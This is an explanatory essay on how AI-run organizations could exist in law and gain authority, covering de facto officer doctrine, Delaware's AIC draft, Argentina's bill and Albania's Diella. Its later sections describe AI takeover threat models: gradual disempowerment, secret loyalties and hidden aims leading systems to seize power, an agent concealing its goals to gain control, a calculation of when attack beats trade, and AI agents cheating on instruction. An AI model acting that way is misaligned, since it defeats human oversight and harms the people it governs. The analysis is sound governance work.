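### The Privy Council's refusal in Rhodesia

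The white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence on November 11, 1965. Five days earlier it had lawfully detained Daniel Madzimbamuto under emergency powers. Those powers expired in February 1966, but the government kept him in prison under new regulations. His wife argued that a rebel government could not make such regulations.

The Rhodesian judges upheld the government's power to detain people, though for different reasons. One thought the regime had become fully lawful within the country. Another, Fieldsend, did not recognize it as a government but was willing to enforce some of its acts out of necessity. Those acts had to be reasonably required for the orderly running of the country, leave citizens' constitutional rights intact, and not help entrench the usurpers.

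In *Madzimbamuto v. Lardner-Burke* (1968), the Privy Council, then the highest court for British colonies, decided against the regime. It accepted the results of the Pakistani and Ugandan cases but found Rhodesia's situation different because neither of those governments had a rival. Britain was still trying to regain control of Rhodesia, so it was too early to say the revolution had succeeded. The majority also refused to uphold the regulations on grounds of necessity, since the British Parliament had declared such acts void and judges could not overrule it.

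Lord Pearce dissented and adopted Fieldsend's test. He pointed out that Britain had made no laws for the colony's everyday needs, so ignoring all of the regime's laws would cause chaos. The doctrine was meant to preserve such things as marriages and land sales, but he would also have used it to uphold the detention without trial, which he thought was necessary for public order.

The Privy Council's ruling had little effect in Rhodesia. The judges there decided they could keep sitting only if they treated the regime as the lawful government, so they did. But in England, the ruling led to a harsher result for private people. *De Facto Officials and Usurpers*, a comment in the *McGill Law Journal*, describes how an English court in *Adams v. Adams* refused to recognize a divorce because the Rhodesian judge had taken office after the declaration of independence. The Namibia opinion, which came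 out soon afterward, would have favored recognizing the divorce.

### Argentina, where validation became routine

On September 6, 1930, General José Félix Uriburu overthrew Argentina's elected president. Four days later the country's Supreme Court (Corte Suprema de Justicia de la Nación, 1930) acknowledged the new government, reasoning that Uriburu controlled the military and police forces needed to keep order and had sworn to uphold the constitution. It also quoted the de facto officer doctrine.

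Groisman (1989), in *Los gobiernos de facto en el derecho argentino*, identifies two problems with this statement. The judges issued it without a case before them, contrary to their usual practice. They also applied the officer doctrine, a rule about officials with defective appointments, to a government that had overthrown the elected one. The doctrine would have protected someone who bought land through a registrar with a faulty appointment, but the court used it to tell Argentines that they could not successfully challenge the new government's title to govern.

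At first the court limited what such governments could do, but over the following decades it accepted more and more.

| Coup | What the new rulers did | What the court accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | Dissolved Congress and governed by decree | Urgent and necessary decrees, except on criminal law, which lapsed when constitutional government returned |
| 1943 | Dissolved Congress again | The same at first. By 1947, after a change of judges, decrees outlasted the regime without approval from Congress |
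| 1955 | Also replaced the Supreme Court's judges | All acts needed for the revolution's aims, including legislation |
| 1966 | Placed their own statute above the constitution and called their decrees laws | In 1973, that decrees already in effect stayed in force until repealed |

The jurist Julio Oyhanarte defended the wider rule by arguing that letting years of decrees lapse at once would cause inconvenience and uncertainty. He also argued that the rulers of 1930 had claimed only executive power, while those of 1955 had claimed legislative power from the start. Groisman observes that this argument let each regime decide the extent of its own authority. Between 1930 and 1983, only two presidents completed the terms they had been elected to serve.

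The court's rulings assured officials and businesses that the decrees would last, which removed one reason to refuse to cooperate with a new junta. The court probably could not have stopped the coup of 1930, however, and it did not cause the later ones. *Golpes na Argentina* argues that the court gave the coup a pseudo-legitimacy. The doctrine ended with the constitutional amendment of 1994, which declares acts of force against the constitutional order incurably void and bars those responsible from public office for life.

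*Texas v. White* differs from the Argentine statement of 1930 mainly in its timing. The American judges ruled after the rebellion had failed, so upholding old marriages and land sales could not help the rebels. The Argentine judges issued their statement within a week of the coup, and it covered decisions that nobody had yet made or relied on.

### Forty thousand building permits

Suppose a city council delegates its building permits to an AI system, which issues 400 a week. After 100 weeks and 40,000 permits, a court finds that state law did not allow the delegation. No such case is known, so these numbers are illustrative.

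If the court voided every permit, owners might have to stop work or demolish what they had built. Banks would hold mortgages on unlawful buildings, and families who had bought finished houses would suffer for a mistake they didn't make. If the court upheld every permit, neighbors would go without the lawful review they were entitled to, and tenants might live in buildings that a competent inspector would have rejected.

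The court could also take a middle course by upholding permits for buildings already under way, canceling unused ones, and ordering safety inspections of the rest. Applicants whom the system had refused could apply again, since reopening a refusal would not require anyone to tear down a house. Most importantly, the court could stop the system from issuing more permits while leaving the old ones in force.

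The council might try to ratify the permits instead. *Norton* suggests that it could do so only if it had the power to issue them itself and followed the procedure for issuing them. If state law required a qualified official to review each application, a single vote on all 40,000 would not be enough. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take one official about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

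A ruling after the first week would have been much easier. An official could have reviewed the 400 permits in about 67 hours. If 20 owners had started building and spent an average of $50,000 each, about $1 million would have been at risk. If half of the 40,000 owners had spent that much by week 100, $1 billion would have been at risk. The money at risk would have grown 1,000-fold while the number of permits grew 100-fold, because owners keep building on the older permits.

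The harm from leaving bad permits in force also grows with their number, so a court would have more reason to intervene if the system had approved thousands of unsafe buildings. But inspectors can check buildings one at a time, while voiding the permits would hurt every owner at once. As permits accumulated, a court would therefore become more likely to uphold most of them, even if its view of the delegation never changed.

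### Could an AI system be a de facto officer?

Whether the first requirement, an office that exists in law, is met depends on how the city set up the system. If the council invented an "automated permit authority" that state law did not allow, *Norton* would be a strong argument against the permits. If the system did the work of the city's existing building inspector, the office would exist in law and the dispute would be about who could fill it.

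The second requirement is an appearance of lawful title. In *State v. Carroll*, which the U.S. Supreme Court discussed at length in *Norton*, Connecticut's highest court listed four situations in which someone counts as a de facto officer. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

| Situation in *State v. Carroll* | Possible AI example |
|---|---|
| No known appointment, but reputation or public acquiescence leads people to submit | Residents have used the system for years, and nobody can find a delegation |
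| A valid appointment, but the officer missed a step such as taking an oath | The council delegated properly but skipped a required audit |
| An invalid appointment, because of a defect the public did not know about | A department head delegated a power that only the council could delegate |
| An appointment under an unconstitutional law, before a court says so | A state law allowed the delegation, and a court later struck it down |

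The first situation matters most for an AI-controlled organization, because public habit can substitute for a formal appointment. But the office must already exist, so habit alone could not turn a private company's system into a public authority.

A court might refuse to extend the doctrine to an AI because officers have always been people. The city's lawyers could reply that the doctrine already covers ineligible officers, such as the Tennessee judge who was too young. But that judge could take an oath, face removal and answer for misconduct. A court could avoid the question by treating the human inspector whose name was on the permits as the officer.

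A different problem would arise if the inspector were a human who held the post in name only. The inspector's title would be valid, but nobody with that title would have made the decisions. The de facto officer doctrine excuses defects in an officer's title, not an officer's failure to decide. In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer borrowed money to pay the sum stated in a computer-generated letter, which appeared to settle his debt. The tax office later demanded more interest. The judges held, by two to one, that the letter did not bind the tax office because no official had actually decided to waive the interest.

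Pintarich was one taxpayer, and the court could rule against him without disturbing anyone else. Judges facing 40,000 households would have much stronger reasons to protect them, either through the officer doctrine or by limiting the effect of their ruling.

A prompt lawsuit would weaken the permit holders' claim to have relied innocently, as it did in Shelby County. But that suit took more than four years to reach a final decision, and the board issued its bonds in the meantime. At 400 permits a week, an AI system would issue more than 80,000 in that time. Opponents would therefore need a court order to stop the system while the case was pending.

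Public notice could help too. The city might have to print on each permit that a lawsuit was under way and that anyone who built did so at their own risk. Developers with lawyers would probably wait, but a family with a leaking roof might go ahead because they had no other way to get a permit, and a judge would find it hard to blame them. The notice would be much fairer, and would limit reliance more, if the city also kept a human inspector applicants could turn to.

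## How can an AI-run organization exist in law today?

An AI system doesn't need to be a legal person to run a company, because the company already is one. Company law gives owners a lot of freedom over how a company makes decisions. They could tell their staff to carry out whatever an AI system decides, or write that rule into the company's founding documents.

Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that an AI agent called Luna already chooses stock, sets prices and hires employees at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The shop opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage.

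Contract law is no obstacle either. The law professor Chesterman (2026) points out in *From Slaves to Synths* that American statutes such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already validate contracts that software makes. The law attributes an algorithm's mistake to the person or company using it, just as a written mistake binds the person who wrote it.

### Bayern's company without members

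In 2016 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that a company's human owners could disappear altogether. Bayern's example was the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and whose internal rules are set out in an operating agreement. The argument has four steps:

1. One person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The member adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular AI system decides.
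3. The member resigns.
4. The company carries on without members, and the AI system goes on making its decisions.

LLC statutes usually dissolve a company that has no members, and the uniform act that many states have adopted does so after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern's argument depends on treating this as a default rule that an operating agreement can override. The lawyer Matthew Scherer examined New York's statute, the uniform act and the case law on legal personhood, and concluded that the memberless company would not work.

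Bayern also described a version that avoids the objection. The founder sets up two LLCs, A and B, and puts both under the AI system's control. The founder then makes A a member of B and B a member of A, and resigns from both. Each company still has one member, so the rule against memberless companies does not apply. Corporation statutes often limit such circular ownership, but LLC statutes tend to be less strict.

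No court is known to have ruled on either version. However, Scherer agreed with Bayern that an AI system could effectively control an LLC and so have the practical equivalent of legal personhood. The easiest way to arrange this without a loophole is for the founder to stay on as the only member and never interfere. The state's register would then show an ordinary company with a human owner.

Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, responded to Bayern in 2017 by warning about "algorithmic entities," companies that no human controls. As *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) summarizes the warning, such companies could help people evade responsibility, assist crime and weaken democratic control. LoPucki expected them to do best in crime, and thought an algorithm could use a company's identity to trade without revealing that it was an algorithm. A ban would be hard to enforce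 because companies can move their legal home and governments compete for their fees. Brensing replies that newer rules on disclosing beneficial owners have addressed some of these concerns, but adds that no jurisdiction has passed a law specifically on forming algorithmic entities.

### The human signature behind Manfred

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, a company that builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company without direct instruction. The company is Aineko LLC, registered in Ohio, according to JBizNews. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) reports that the agent applied online to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for an employer identification number, the federal tax number that American businesses use, and received it within seconds. The agent also opened an insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. ClawBank also advertised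 its service in the announcement, saying that other agents could now form companies through it.

Manfred could fill in the forms, but an application for a tax number must name a "responsible party." National Law Review explains that this must be a natural person unless the applicant is a government body. The State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* adds that for most companies the responsible party is whoever can control the entity and its funds. Someone who acts in name only cannot fill the role, and an individual with authority to bind the company must sign the form. Under the Ohio Revised Code (2021), a new LLC must also file a signed acceptance from its statutory agent, who receives legal papers on its behalf.

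The personal blog Rentier Digital says there was "no human in the financial loop," but also that ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, filled in a form. Whoever signed the tax application told the IRS, in effect, that a human could control Aineko and its money. Either that was true and Manfred runs the company only as long as that person allows it, or Manfred controls the company and the application was wrong.

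Forming a company with AI can require little from a person. In *Form Your LLC in Claude*, from the rival vendor Meow, a founder describes asking the AI model Claude to set up a Delaware LLC. The founder gave an identity-checking service a Social Security number, a driver's license and a selfie, and the software did the rest without further prompts. The check proves that a real person took part, but not that this person will make any of the company's decisions.

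ClawBank later said that two incorporated AI agents had signed a contract with each other. According to Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian*, the agents chose the deal, which was for a logo, after Conder told them to find another legal entity and buy or sell something.

### Delaware's draft for AI-managed companies

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, is considering a new kind of company that an AI agent would manage openly. Delaware News reports that a resolution assigned the state's AI Commission to draft the law. The June 2, 2026 draft, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

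An AIC would have an AI agent as its manager and exactly one member. The manager would run the business and keep a signed record of every action it took. The member could close the company at any time. If the company lost its AI agent, the member would have to run it and appoint a new agent within 30 days. The company could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, and its name would have to show that it was an AIC.

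AICs could operate only in a "regulatory sandbox," a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules. A committee with ten voting members, including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice, would decide whom to admit. Each test could last up to 24 months. Applicants would have to swear that they could terminate the AI agent, and officials could order an AIC to dissolve. Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose who was behind it, when the test would end, and that Delaware did not endorse it.

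The draft rules out Bayern's first route, because an AIC without a member dissolves and the operating agreement cannot change that rule. An AIC also cannot be a member of another AIC, which prevents the simplest form of circular ownership. But an ordinary Delaware LLC can be an AIC's member, and the draft does not expressly prohibit the AIC from buying the LLC that owns it. The committee would probably object if it noticed such a purchase, so the gap would matter more if AICs were ever allowed outside the sandbox.

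Lawsuits over an AI system's conduct can depend on what someone knew and intended, as fraud claims usually do. Under the draft, courts would presume that the agent and the company knew any fact the agent held or could work out. They would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences a prudent person could have foreseen.

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), John Nay, the chief executive of the AI compliance firm Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, made the public case for the AIC. They write that an AIC could sue in its own name at the agent's direction, but under the draft, only the member could start a lawsuit in the company's name. They also write that the member could be a person or an entity, but the sandbox would admit only Delaware entities, so the human owner could be at least one company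 removed from the AIC. Customers would have to be organizations too, which appears to rule out selling directly to consumers during a test.

### Who would pay for an AIC's mistakes?

Investors would want an AIC mainly for its liability shield. The member would not owe the company's debts unless the company had too little capital, the member had used it for fraud or willful lawbreaking, or the member had let it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.

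Among other conditions, an AIC would have to hold at least a minimum amount of cash, set by the secretary of state, and its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than that minimum. If the minimum were $50,000 and the company owed $200,000, it would need more than $250,000 in assets, including at least $50,000 in cash. A company that held only slightly more than this could pay only a small part of a $5 million loss caused by its agent.

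Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the proposed shield excessively generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). But it could be much less generous than it looks, because the member must add capital whenever the company needs it to stay adequately funded, and creditors can enforce that duty. After a $5 million loss, creditors could argue that the member must make up the shortfall. The member would answer that the shield also covers indirect liability "by way of contribution." The draft does not settle which argument should win, and this may be the most important question in the bill for an injured party.

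The draft had not reached the General Assembly as of November 19, 2026, Quinn reports. Spotlight Delaware expects lawmakers to take it up in 2027, and it would need three-fifths of each house to pass. On October 26, James Comer, chair of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI programs.

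Several of the proposal's backers would gain from it. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the framework, and The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Nay promoted it with an official who would help run it. Delaware would also gain, because company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would hugely benefit those revenues. None of this shows that the proposal is bad, but Delaware would be judging a test whose success would bring it money.

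### Argentina's non-human corporations

In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 general corporations law. The bill would create a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots could run, with human shareholders optional, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026).

Even the most autonomous version would need humans. A human legal representative would have to perform any act that requires a person's signature. A human promoter would be liable without limit for the company's obligations at formation. Where money-laundering rules apply, the company would also need a human compliance officer.

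How severe the promoter's liability is depends on the meaning of "at formation." If the words cover only what the company owes when it starts, the promoter would not have to pay for a disaster five years later. If they also cover later liabilities, few people with money would agree to be promoters, and companies might recruit people with no assets to lose.

President Javier Milei argues that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate because officials would have a named entity to pursue. His government also wants to attract AI ventures that would rather not have a human board. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, responding to Milei's comparison of the plan to the Dutch East India Company, objects that removing an accountable human creates the gap in liability that company law exists to prevent. As of July 2026, it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the bill.

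| Form | Who stands behind it | Who owes its debts | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLC with a passive member | A member who never interferes | Usually the company alone | Available now |
| Bayern's memberless LLC | Nobody, once the founder resigns | The company alone | Disputed and untested in court |
| Delaware AIC | One Delaware entity, which can close the company | The company, though the member must keep it funded | Draft, not introduced by November 2026 |
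| Argentine non-human corporation, most autonomous version | A representative and a promoter, and sometimes a compliance officer | The company, plus the promoter for obligations at formation | Before Congress in July 2026 |

### Why one permissive jurisdiction matters

Courts generally accept that a company exists if it was validly formed under the law of its home jurisdiction, and American courts usually look to that same law to decide whether its owners are liable for its debts. Companies therefore rarely have to wait for recognition the way a new state can. Foreign ministries decide one by one whether to recognize a new state, and Somaliland waited 34 years for the first member of the United Nations to do so.

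The European Court of Justice went further in its 1999 *Centros* decision. A Danish couple had avoided Denmark's minimum capital rule by forming a company in England, where it did no business. Denmark refused to register a branch of the company. The court held that Denmark had to register the branch but could still act against fraud. *Centros* binds only members of the European Union, but it shows how lenient rules in one country can weaken stricter rules in another.

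New types of company can also spread by imitation. Wyoming created the first American LLC in 1977, and within about twenty years every state had a similar law. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez hope the AIC will spread as widely in the same way. The Delaware draft would help by letting the sandbox committee agree with other states and foreign regulators to accept each other's participants. This is the part of the proposal closest to the way states recognize one another.

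Chesterman writes that a state could clearly go beyond companies and give an AI system legal personality of its own, and that other states would likely recognize it. This prediction is based on how courts treat foreign companies, and it could fail if enough governments considered AI personality a threat to public policy. Courts accept foreign companies partly because refusing would disrupt ordinary trade, and they would have less reason to accept a new kind of legal person with no established trade.

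A country that recognizes a foreign company can still restrict what it does there, for example by requiring a license to run a bank or a clinic. But an AI-run company that only bought, sold and hired would need few licenses in most places, so incorporating in one permissive jurisdiction could let it operate in many others.

### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022 in a law that also covers animals and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI, so it would also apply to personhood granted by another jurisdiction.

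Kentucky may also deny AI legal personhood. State representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a law under which AI could not count as a person or shield anyone from criminal liability, James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

Laws of this kind do not seem to apply to a company that is merely run by AI. They deny personhood to the AI system, but the legal person here is the company. Luna could keep managing its shop in Salt Lake City without any official treating Luna as a person. The Delaware AIC is a slightly harder case, because the draft defines "person" to include the AI agent where the word refers to the company's manager. Utah officials could object to that definition, or they could ignore it and accept the company.

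A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company. That would rule out an AIC under Ohio law, but it would be much less effective against an ordinary company whose human manager approved everything an AI system proposed, because humans would still hold all the positions the bill covers.

### Which AI is running the company?

A court has to identify an AI system before holding it responsible, which is difficult when the system can be copied. If one copy defrauds a supplier, it is unclear whether the wrongdoer is that copy, all the copies or the underlying model. Punishing a copy may also achieve nothing if an identical one replaces it.

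*How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) divides the problem of identifying AIs into two. "Thin" identity means linking an AI system's action to a human who can be held responsible for it. "Thick" identity means picking out an AI agent that lasts over time and has coherent goals, so that the law can influence what it does. A registration number could solve the thin problem, but a court could not tell from it whether the agents using that number have the same goals.

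To solve both problems, they propose the "A-corp", a company that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its human owner would supply the thin identity, and the thick identity would develop through competition over resources. The A-corp would own the computing power and money its AI systems needed for their goals, so a system in control would have good reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps that let in agents with conflicting goals would waste resources and tend to fail. Over time, the surviving A-corps would behave like single agents and avoid lawsuits that could cost them money.

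This deals with copying well, because the A-corp's assets would be at risk whichever copy acted, so a court would not need to identify the copy. But the mechanism assumes that AI systems can recognize each other's goals. An agent that hid its goals could gain a share of control, and two copies of one model might develop different goals after working for different clients.

Under the proposal, a fine would deter an A-corp only if its AI systems care about keeping what the company owns, so the law would rely on durable organizations whose AI managers want to hold on to resources. Such organizations would be easier to sue than a swarm of anonymous agents, but they would also be better placed to accumulate wealth and influence.

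### Would legal status protect people or shield them from blame?

Supporters of legal status for AI-run firms point out that AI agents already trade. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would drive this activity offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. A registered company would give injured people a defendant with money. Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that tort, contract and agency law alone cannot deal with such agents, because courts also need ways to identify who is responsible and make sure funds are available.

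LoPucki also thought that companies could evade bans by moving across borders, but drew the opposite conclusion. If AI-run companies can move wherever the rules are loosest, a jurisdiction that welcomes them may attract the firms that want the benefits of legal status, while those most in need of supervision stay hidden. Delaware could observe how volunteers behave in its sandbox, but would learn little from them about operators who never apply.

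In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that capable AI systems whose goals conflict with people's would be less dangerous if they had rights to own property, make contracts and sue. A system that can own nothing and make no enforceable deals has little to gain from peace, and each side may fear that the other will strike first. These rights would let both sides profit from trade, and neither would want to lose that trade by fighting.

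The argument that trade would keep an AI system peaceful depends on how much the trade is worth to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that peaceful trade is worth 3 a year to the system, an attack would bring it 10 once and end all trade, and it values each year's gain at 90% of the previous year's. Trade is then worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 in total, so the system does better by staying peaceful. If it came to need less from people and trade was worth only 0.5 a year, the total would be 5, and it would do better by attacking. The argument is therefore most convincing for systems that still depend on human workers, suppliers and courts.

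An AIC would not give the AI system the incentive that Salib and Goldstein have in mind, because the system would manage property but own none that it could lose. The company's profits would go to the member, who could also replace the agent or close the company.

Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, but that none has to and for now none should. Chesterman argues that a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to humans, while an AI system may be opaque even to its makers. Making an AI system a legal person could let people hide behind "synthetic fronts." If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which would be pointless if the car owned nothing. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, has similarly written that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

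The two camps disagree less about companies than about personhood. Chesterman would accept corporate structures for AI systems if any limit on liability were transparent and followed the rules that bind other companies, and also favors requiring financial security against harm. Delaware's capital and disclosure rules are meant to do much of this. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much money should be available to cover the company's liabilities and whether its owners should have to add more. A well-funded AIC could leave victims better off than an ordinary LLC that is run by an AI system and has $500 in the bank.

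### Limited and revocable status

Some proposals would give AI systems a legal role that people could later withdraw. Brensing, who runs the AGI Rights Project, suggests having an AI system work through an operating company with a narrow purpose, owned by a holding company that humans control. The holding company would bear ultimate liability and could undo the arrangement. Brensing is developing a pilot that uses limited companies in the European Union. The structure needs little new law because it resembles an ordinary parent company and subsidiary. However, it protects people only if the humans in the holding company pay attention.

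Under Delaware's proposal, an AIC's member could close it, officials could suspend it, and the act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless legislators extended it. Legislators could also amend or repeal the rules for existing AICs at any time.

An AI-run organization's legal status becomes harder to revoke once others rely on it, for example if an AI has issued thousands of a city's building permits. The draft addresses this by requiring applicants to plan how they would wind down, and to keep performing any continuing duties after a test ends or find someone else to perform them. A company that sold logos could close within a week, but one that managed payroll for 300 businesses would need a successor ready first. If no human-run firm could do the work at the same price, the company's customers would probably ask the legislature for an extension. Patibanda-Sanchez has already said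 that the state wants to move the AIC out of the sandbox and into permanent law if the tests go well.

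## How could such an organization go from doing business to being obeyed?

An AI-controlled organization would gain authority only if people came to treat its directions as binding, including people who had never signed a contract with it. A payroll company that 300 businesses cannot easily replace still has no authority over them, because they pay it for a service and can ignore its views on everything else.

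An AI-controlled organization could come to be obeyed in at least five ways. An official could stop overruling an AI system, or customers could become unable to replace one. A recognized human could front for the system. A company could acquire the powers of a government, or people could hand over power on purpose. No AI-controlled organization is known to have gained real authority in any of these ways, and the evidence for them ranges from well-documented history to forecasts about technology that does not exist yet.

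### An official who stops overruling the AI

Suppose an AI system recommends 20 contract awards a week to a procurement officer, who must approve each one. The officer spends two hours on each file, which fills a 40-hour week, and rejects two or three. The system's choices usually turn out well, so the ministry raises the system's workload to 200 awards a week. Reading them all would take 400 hours, so the officer starts signing the whole batch on Friday afternoon. Suppliers still obey the officer's signed decisions, but the AI system now makes them.

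Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition will push institutions of every kind to give AI systems more control, even if no AI system seeks power. AI systems can work without rest, and a firm can copy them for the price of the computing power. Firms that insist on close human oversight will therefore tend to lose to firms that don't, and the volume of AI work will become too large for people to check.

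Kulveit and colleagues also think that governments serve people partly because people vote and partly because states depend on their work. A state that raised most of its revenue by taxing AI companies' profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Strikes would lose their force if AI systems could do the strikers' jobs.

This route depends on people no longer using a power to refuse that they still formally hold. Critics of Kulveit and colleagues' paper doubt that this would leave AI in charge. They argue that if AI systems reliably do what their owners ask, power will go to shareholders, politicians or dictators, who can always ask for something else. They add that voters who dislike the results can ask their own AI systems what went wrong. Kulveit and colleagues hold that making individual systems faithful to their designers is not enough, because institutions would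 still be under pressure to cut people out.

The critics have a strong point about society as a whole, since the paper does not show that power would end up with AI systems rather than their owners. The argument is much easier to make for a single office. The procurement officer still has the authority to reject any award, but after two years of signing unread files, would not know which one to reject or notice if the system stopped following the ministry's wishes.

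People do comply with an office without knowing how it reached its decision. *Albania is Showing the Perils of Outsourcing Democracy to Algorithms*, by Jasperse (2025), cites Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, in which an automated system demanded that welfare recipients repay debts that did not exist. In 2020 the Australian government agreed to refund A$721 million. People had paid only partly out of respect for the office, since the government could also take the money out of their tax refunds. The software was much simpler than modern AI, which suggests that the demands' official source mattered more than the technology behind them.

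### Albania's AI minister

Albania gave an AI system a government title first, with decision-making power to follow. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use government services online. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of the cabinet, with an avatar in traditional dress. IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* reports that Rama promised to transfer procurement decisions to Diella gradually, which was supposed to eliminate bribery. According to DW, Diella told parliament, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," before opposition lawmakers disrupted the session.

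Jasperse, a lawyer from Albania, objected that the constitution assumes ministers are people who can answer for what they do. The government had also disclosed nothing about Diella's training data or the criteria for awarding public money.

Eleven months after Diella's appointment, the government had still not fully explained how it would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By then prosecutors were accusing senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks, though the suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development. An actor, Anila Bisha, had sued the government for using her face and voice without permission, which the government denies.

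Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned Diella, but the court rejected their request by a majority vote on October 8, 2026. In its announcement, reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court declared that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. The judges found that the disputed wording could affect only the prime minister's own legal position and that there was no constitutional officeholder whose appointment they could review. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) summarizes the reasoning in its headline, which says that no new ministry exists.

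The opposition therefore lost largely because Albania legally had no AI minister to remove. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) notes that the decrees remain in force. By then, Rama had partly retreated from the original promise. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) quotes him telling the UN General Assembly in September that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every public decision must have a legal mandate, a human institution and a name behind it.

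Diella is almost the opposite of a nominal human, because the machine has the title while people keep the power. The case is weak evidence that AI systems can gain authority and better evidence that a title alone gives them little of it. The court's ruling would be of limited use against an official who signed everything an AI system recommended, because the official would still hold the power on paper.

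### A service nobody can replace

Weber's big bank gained authority over smaller banks when its managers could give orders and expect obedience. An AI-controlled company might reach the same point if its customers had nowhere else to go. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment" as one way this could happen. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, firms stop training humans for it and workers stop learning it, so the human alternative begins to disappear before AI takes over.

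Suppose an AI-controlled company schedules the ships at a port. In the first year, the human planners still work in the building, and going back to them would cost the port $2 million. Five years later they have retired, and going back to human planning would cost $60 million in training and delays. If the company now tells the port to buy a particular kind of crane, at an extra cost of $5 million, the port complies because replacing the company would cost more. In the first year, it would have dismissed the company rather than spend the extra $5 million.

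Such orders can also reach people who have never dealt with the company. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks require shops to follow a security standard for card data. No legislature wrote the standard, and most shopkeepers have never negotiated with a card network. Their banks pass the requirement on by contract, and a shop that ignores it risks losing the ability to take cards.

All this assumes that the service stays irreplaceable. Governments have long experience with monopolies, and have capped railway fares, split up telephone companies and nationalized power stations. A regulator could order the scheduling company to license its software to a rival or stop giving instructions about cranes. Such orders work less well if only the AI system can run the port, because seizing the servers would not make the system cooperate. But few services are likely to be that hard to replace, particularly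 while several developers sell models of similar ability.

Even a company that succeeded this way would probably gain only narrow authority. People at the port would obey it about cranes and berths but would have no reason to let it settle their divorces.

### A recognized human who fronts for the AI

A president or company chair could also act as a front for an AI system, keeping the title, giving the speeches and signing the orders while the system made the decisions. Unlike an overworked official, who might drift into this arrangement without noticing, a front accepts it knowingly, perhaps because the system helped them win office or made them rich.

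The closest research concerns people who use AI to seize power, which is a different danger. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. It identifies three ways in which advanced AI could remove this check:

- A leader could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to that leader.
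- Someone at an AI company could build in secret loyalties, which each generation of systems would then pass on to the next.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover or design weapons.

In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let the plan go ahead. Foreign governments would have no new ruler to recognize, since the president was already in office.

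Some experimental evidence suggests that AI staff would refuse less often than people. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked human and AI agents to do tasks for someone else, such as reporting die rolls that determined a payment. The AI agents followed instructions to cheat far more often than the humans did.

The AI system itself ends up in control only if the human becomes unable or unwilling to take the power back. Forethought mentions that this could happen if coup leaders unknowingly relied on AI systems with hidden aims, and those systems later seized power for themselves. A ruler who had replaced every guard and clerk with AI systems would have no human staff to call on.

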